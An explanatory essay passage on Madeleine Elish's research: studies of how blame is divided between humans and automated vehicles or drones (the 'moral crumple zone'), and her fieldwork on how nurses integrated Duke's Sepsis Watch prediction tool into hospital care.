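Studies of partly automated cars support Elish's idea. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a 2022 study, 250 people read scenarios based on how drivers really behave in such cars. They blamed the driver most, even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. Edmond Awad and Sydney Levine led a larger study, described in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. They presented fatal crashes to 5,000 respondents, including some in which a human driver wrongly took control from the car. When the human and the car had both made a mistake, respondents tended to blame the human more.

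People judge differently when the car drives itself completely, usually blaming the manufacturer. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared identical accidents with a human driver and with an autonomous vehicle. In five of six scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous vehicle more and trusted it less. The result was strongly reversed in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how capable people thought the vehicle was. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, participants held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did.

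The moral crumple zone therefore seems to occur mainly under shared control, when a person is still at the wheel and can be blamed. The experiments suggest that much of the blame will move to the companies if cars stop needing a supervisor.

One recent survey points the other way. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions*, asked 34 staff at a Japanese fire station about a future ambulance that needs nobody at the wheel or pedals. If it crashed on an ordinary trip, 21 would hold the crew on board primarily responsible, eight the manufacturer or its driving system, and five the fire department. The figures for emergency trips were similar. Those who blamed the crew on both kinds of trip assigned it about 85% of the responsibility. The respondents would be riding in the ambulance themselves, so their answers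 may reflect professional duty more than a belief that the crew was in control. One would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash. The sample is small and comes from a single station.

None of these studies reproduces the situation Elish describes. Their participants learn the facts at once from a neutral text, but after a real accident the public hears first from police, companies and reporters, who may not yet know what the software did.

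### How researchers use the idea in 2026

Later authors have mostly adopted the term without debate and now apply it well beyond vehicles. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's accuracy), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) list six lessons from industrial disasters that they think AI developers have failed to learn. One lesson, "kick the can", is that organisations push difficult decisions down to operators and then blame them for the results. In their AI example, a medical chatbot recommends a dangerous drug, and the blame falls on the nurse whose job was to catch the error. They add the Chernobyl operators to Elish's examples and recall a 1915 principle of factory safety, that a machine should not run until the worker has taken the necessary precaution. That principle gives engineers something to build, which Elish's article does not. But the paper takes its account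 of Flight 447 largely from her, so it is not independent evidence that the pattern is common.

In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) applies the term to rescue workers who supervise drone swarms. This is harder than monitoring one machine because the operator sees only a combined picture that software has already filtered. Longo warns that blame will tend to fall on the operator unless the organisation has assigned responsibility to specific roles. Longo reviews existing literature and does not test whether assigning responsibility in advance prevents this.

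Operators may not accept the blame. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people watch videos from a simulated delivery drone that ran into ten emergencies. Participants had seven seconds to choose among six actions in each emergency, but an AI system limited some of them to four, two or one throughout the experiment. The last emergency always ended in a crash. People with only one option felt less responsible for that crash than the other participants did, but they did not hold the system's developer more responsible, so in effect some of the responsibility went to nobody.

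Two options made people feel about as responsible as six did. A company could therefore make its operators feel responsible by adding a second option that doesn't really help them, and Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". They also found that only the people with a single option made more accurate decisions, because the AI always left the correct action available. They question whether the law should require a human overseer where safety improves only when that person has no choice to make.

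## What did she find when AI was put to use in workplaces and hospitals?

In her research on farms, grocery stores and a hospital, Elish studied ordinary working days, whereas her accident studies start after something has gone wrong. She looked at what people had to do before a new system was useful to them.

Elish and Alexandra Mateescu wrote about the farms and stores in *AI in Context*, published through Data & Society in January 2019. According to APO's *Madeleine Elish*, a page in an online library of policy research, the report covers the difficulty of integrating technologies such as crop-management tools, "smart" tractors and self-checkout stands. Self-checkout, for example, moves work without removing it. Shoppers scan and bag their own groceries, unpaid, and an employee still has to come over when the machine rejects an item. In the report's subtitle, Elish and Mateescu call this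 work "the labor of integrating new technologies", and Elish's hospital study examines it in much more detail.

### Sepsis Watch

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can damage organs and kill. Elish (2018), in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*, cites an official estimate of about 250,000 deaths a year in the United States. Sepsis often develops within hours, but no single test confirms it, and blood cultures can take a day or two. One clinician told her that the diagnosis often comes down to "gut instinct". Once doctors have diagnosed sepsis, treatment is usually straightforward and follows a standard list of steps, including antibiotics.

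Doctors at Duke University Hospital in North Carolina proposed a project to improve sepsis care, and the emergency department began using the resulting tool, Sepsis Watch, in November 2018. Elish wrote about the tool with the team that built it. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) reports that the clinicians thought most failures came from not following up on treatment, and fewer from missed diagnoses. Most of the software therefore tracks whether each patient has received every listed step of care.

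The predictions come from a deep-learning model, a program that learned patterns from the records of about 50,000 earlier admissions. Every hour it uses each emergency patient's medical history, vital signs, laboratory results and medication to estimate how likely the patient is to meet the hospital's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. An iPad app shows each patient as a coloured card: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high and black for patients who already meet the criteria.

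The model is good at ranking patients. On six months of emergency visits in 2018 it scored 0.943, which means it would rank a patient who developed sepsis above one who did not about 94% of the time. But sepsis is fairly uncommon even in an emergency department. Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues (2020), in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, found it in 6.5% of adult patients over the same months. The model therefore still produces many false alarms, and at the threshold for a red card only about one warning in five was correct.

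Duke had reason to worry about false alarms because an earlier alert system had fired more than 100 times a day for some patients, and staff had cancelled 86% of its pop-ups. This time the designers sent the alerts to rapid response nurses, who help with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital. When a red or black card appears, a nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient. The physician decides whether to treat, and the nurse then tracks the treatment on the app. The nurse may not diagnose or treat sepsis independently.

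Elish's 2018 paper draws on about 20 hours of interviews and 15 hours of observation, done before the tool went into use. By her paper with Sendak and Futoma, the total had reached 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation. Her funding came from outside Duke, but the developers had asked for her help, and she co-authored two of their papers. She had much better access to them than she had to drone crews, but she was somewhat less independent because people she was studying helped write some of the conclusions.

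### Repair work

*Repairing Innovation*, Elish and Watkins's 2020 report on the study, describes the arrival of Sepsis Watch as a series of breakages in the habits, ranks and channels of information that hospital staff relied on. Someone had to mend or replace these before the tool could work as intended. Elish and Watkins call this repair work, and at Duke nurses did most of it.

Nurses do not usually phone senior doctors to suggest a diagnosis. Hao reports in *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* that one nurse remembered thinking "Are you kidding me?" when she heard the plan to have nurses do this. The nurses were calling about patients they had never seen, and they often did not know the physicians, who worked in a different part of the hospital.

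The nurses found ways to make the calls go better. Before phoning, they read the patient's chart so they could answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. They avoided calling at the end of a shift, asked whether the doctor was busy, and combined several patients into one call. Head nurses held pizza parties to build enthusiasm among their colleagues. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes many of the same tactics, based on interviews with eight nurses and seven physicians in early 2019. Elish did not take part, so the study is useful support for hers. It is not fully independent, because several of the researchers had also built the tool and four of the fifteen interviewees had helped design it.

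Some of these repairs caused delays. Sepsis appeared on average about two hours after admission, so a warning soon loses its value. Sandhu and colleagues found that nurses sometimes waited for more information to appear in the record before they called. Hao reports that the nurses settled on one call a day about several patients, which would have been far too late for many of them. Sandhu and colleagues mention grouped calls but no daily limit, so Hao may have simplified the practice.

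The physicians were less enthusiastic than the nurses. Some resented the interruptions, and one complained that the phone rang an hour after every order for blood cultures. This might happen because the model's inputs include things doctors do when they already suspect sepsis, such as giving antibiotics or ordering certain blood tests. They are included because they make the model's predictions more accurate, but a doctor may not learn much from a warning that depends on the doctor's own suspicion. Duke later stopped requiring nurses to call physicians who had already started treatment or clearly ruled sepsis out.

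Elish and Watkins argue that repair work often goes unseen and undervalued because people in AI give the credit to those who invent and build, work they describe as typically elite and masculine. But the nurses Sandhu and colleagues interviewed took pride in their new role, and one preferred it to turning and cleaning patients on the ward. Duke also put some money into integration by creating a full-time post to work with the staff using the tool.

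### Trusting a model that gives no reasons

Physicians sometimes asked why the model had flagged a patient, and the nurses could not tell them. The developers had chosen accuracy over a model that people could interpret. Sendak and colleagues, including Elish, defend this choice. In their view, a hospital needs good evidence that a model works more than it needs an explanation of how it works. Experts do not agree on a definition of sepsis or fully understand its causes, and the treatment is largely the same whatever the cause. Doctors also rely every day on laboratory tests whose workings they do not understand in detail.

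Elish found that statistics persuaded managers, but clinicians responded more to individual cases, partly because they could imagine making the same mistake. The team supplied both kinds of evidence. They also wrote a one-page "Model Facts" sheet, based on a drug label, that warned staff not to use the tool in intensive care without further testing. An outside board monitored safety, and the team discussed switching the system off if it missed its targets.

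They drew four recommendations from this experience, and none requires an interpretable model. Developers should define the problem with the people who face it, build relationships with everyone involved, respect professional judgment, and keep collecting feedback after the launch.

The defence works better for sepsis than for many other conditions. Elish points out that in cardiogenic shock, when the heart cannot pump enough blood, the right treatment depends on the cause. She also discusses a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. They did die less often, but only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A doctor who trusted the model might have sent them home. An accuracy test on the same hospital's records would probably not have revealed the problem, but someone who could see what the model had learned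 might have noticed it.

Staff also made up their own explanations of the system. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, a *WIRED* article about the study, describes a nurse who believed that the system searched records for keywords, which it does not do, and a doctor who told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. The team changed its training and documentation after feedback from the nurses.

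The recommendation to respect professional judgment also has a drawback, because the physician who makes the final decision will probably also take the blame if a patient dies after a warning that nobody could explain. One nurse told Sandhu and colleagues that some doctors had worried about malpractice suits if they decided not to treat a patient who turned out to have sepsis. This looks like a possible moral crumple zone, the concept from Elish's earlier work. Elish and the Duke team say they are concerned with holding designers and managers accountable, but their paper does not explain how a court or a hospital would divide responsibility in such a case.

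### Did patients do better?

Elish's studies did not measure whether more patients survived. The Duke team left that question to a registered clinical trial. The team aimed more modestly to manage sepsis care better, which did not necessarily mean fewer deaths.

Hospital managers told Elish and Watkins that the tool had "dramatically improved" care, according to Royer (2020), who summarized the report for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *Repairing Innovation*. Hao wrote that the tool had dramatically reduced deaths, but described the evidence as anecdotal. *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* credits the tool with better compliance with treatment guidelines, but its supporting figures come from before the launch, when about 62% of patients received antibiotics within three hours, so they cannot show an improvement.

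If care did improve, the model may not be the only cause. Royer reports that Elish and Watkins wondered whether the nurses' calls had helped simply by reminding doctors about sepsis. One physician told Sandhu and colleagues about imagining "the Sepsis Watch people upstairs" looking down and waiting for their call. To separate the model's effect from that of the reminders, a hospital would have to compare these calls with similar reminders made without the model.

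*Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, a 2024 study of a tool other than Sepsis Watch, compares outcomes at two emergency departments before and after they adopted a deep-learning model. Compliance with the treatment steps rose by 5 percentage points, and deaths in hospital from sepsis fell by 1.9 points, although other changes at the hospitals may have contributed. Nurses reported telling a doctor about the warning in about 55% of cases, and in those cases patients got antibiotics sooner. This fits Elish's view that much depends on the person who passes the warning on. The researchers believed they were the first to link a deep-learning model in live use to better outcomes for sepsis patients, so they evidently knew of no such result for Sepsis Watch.

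### Learning from one hospital

All of Elish's sepsis research comes from Duke, a large and prestigious research hospital, and other hospitals may be quite different. She accepts this and makes it part of her argument. She told Hao that Sepsis Watch succeeded largely because its makers had built it for one emergency department, and that "you can't just develop one thing in one place" and expect to use it everywhere. A guide at the hospital made the same point to her as a joke: "If you've seen one academic hospital, you've seen one academic hospital." She describes keeping that local fit at scale as an unsolved problem.

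This answer works better for the tool than for her own findings. If hospitals differ so much, some may need far less repair work than Duke did, or work of another kind. There is a little evidence from elsewhere. The *WIRED* article mentions a Google system that detected diabetic eye disease with 90% accuracy but rejected more than a fifth of patients' images in Thai clinics, partly because of the lighting. That supports her claim that local conditions matter, but not the claim that nurses end up doing most of the repairs.

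Duke treated the model as more than a local tool, licensing it to a start-up, Cohere Med, in July 2019, before the trial had reported. Valan and colleagues have since tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system, according to the same sepsis review. Such a test can show whether the predictions hold for new patients, but not whether nurses at another hospital could persuade the doctors to listen.

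### Data science as fieldwork

Elish also thinks data scientists should be more modest about what their models know. She and danah boyd developed this idea in "Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and AI", and she summarises it in *The Stakes of Uncertainty*. They compare data scientists with ethnographers. Both immerse themselves in detail, pick out what seems important based on their training and intuition, and keep revising their account until it fits. Anthropologists have spent decades examining how their own position and choices limit what they can find out. Elish and boyd want data scientists to do the same, and propose thinking of machine learning as "computational ethnography".

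Computer scientists were having a related argument. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, told a major machine-learning conference that the field had become "alchemy" because people were building systems that worked without understanding why. Yann LeCun of Facebook called this insulting and wrong, and said it made no sense to abandon methods that worked because theory could not yet explain them. Elish does not take a side. She advises admitting a model's limits and continuing to test it after launch, which a hospital can do whichever side is right.

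The comparison with ethnography is weak in one respect, because an ethnographer can ask people what they are doing and why, while a model has only the records. Someone spending time on the wards could have learned that asthma patients with pneumonia went straight to intensive care, which the pneumonia model could not learn from its records. Her work at Duke is perhaps a better argument for putting ethnographers on the team than for calling machine learning a kind of ethnography.

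### Assessing impacts

The "Model Facts" sheet was a voluntary attempt to record what a system can do and where it may fail. Algorithmic impact assessment would make such records part of regulation. Elish wrote *Assembling Accountability* with Watkins, Emanuel Moss, Ranjit Singh and Jacob Metcalf. According to APO, the report describes the difficulties of designing these assessments and offers a framework for judging existing and proposed schemes.

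Elish and her colleagues were concerned that the "impacts" in an assessment can differ from the harms people actually suffer, because whoever decides what to measure may choose whatever is easiest to count or suits the organisation.

American hospitals must report how often they complete the recommended treatment for sepsis, and Duke used this measure to define the main goal of its Sepsis Watch project. The measure is sensible because research links the treatment to better outcomes, but a hospital could raise its score without saving more lives. Patients might also care about things the score leaves out, such as unnecessary antibiotics after a false alarm. The Duke team relied on an ethics board and clinicians to represent patients' interests, and Elish interviewed clinicians, technologists and administrators, but not patients.
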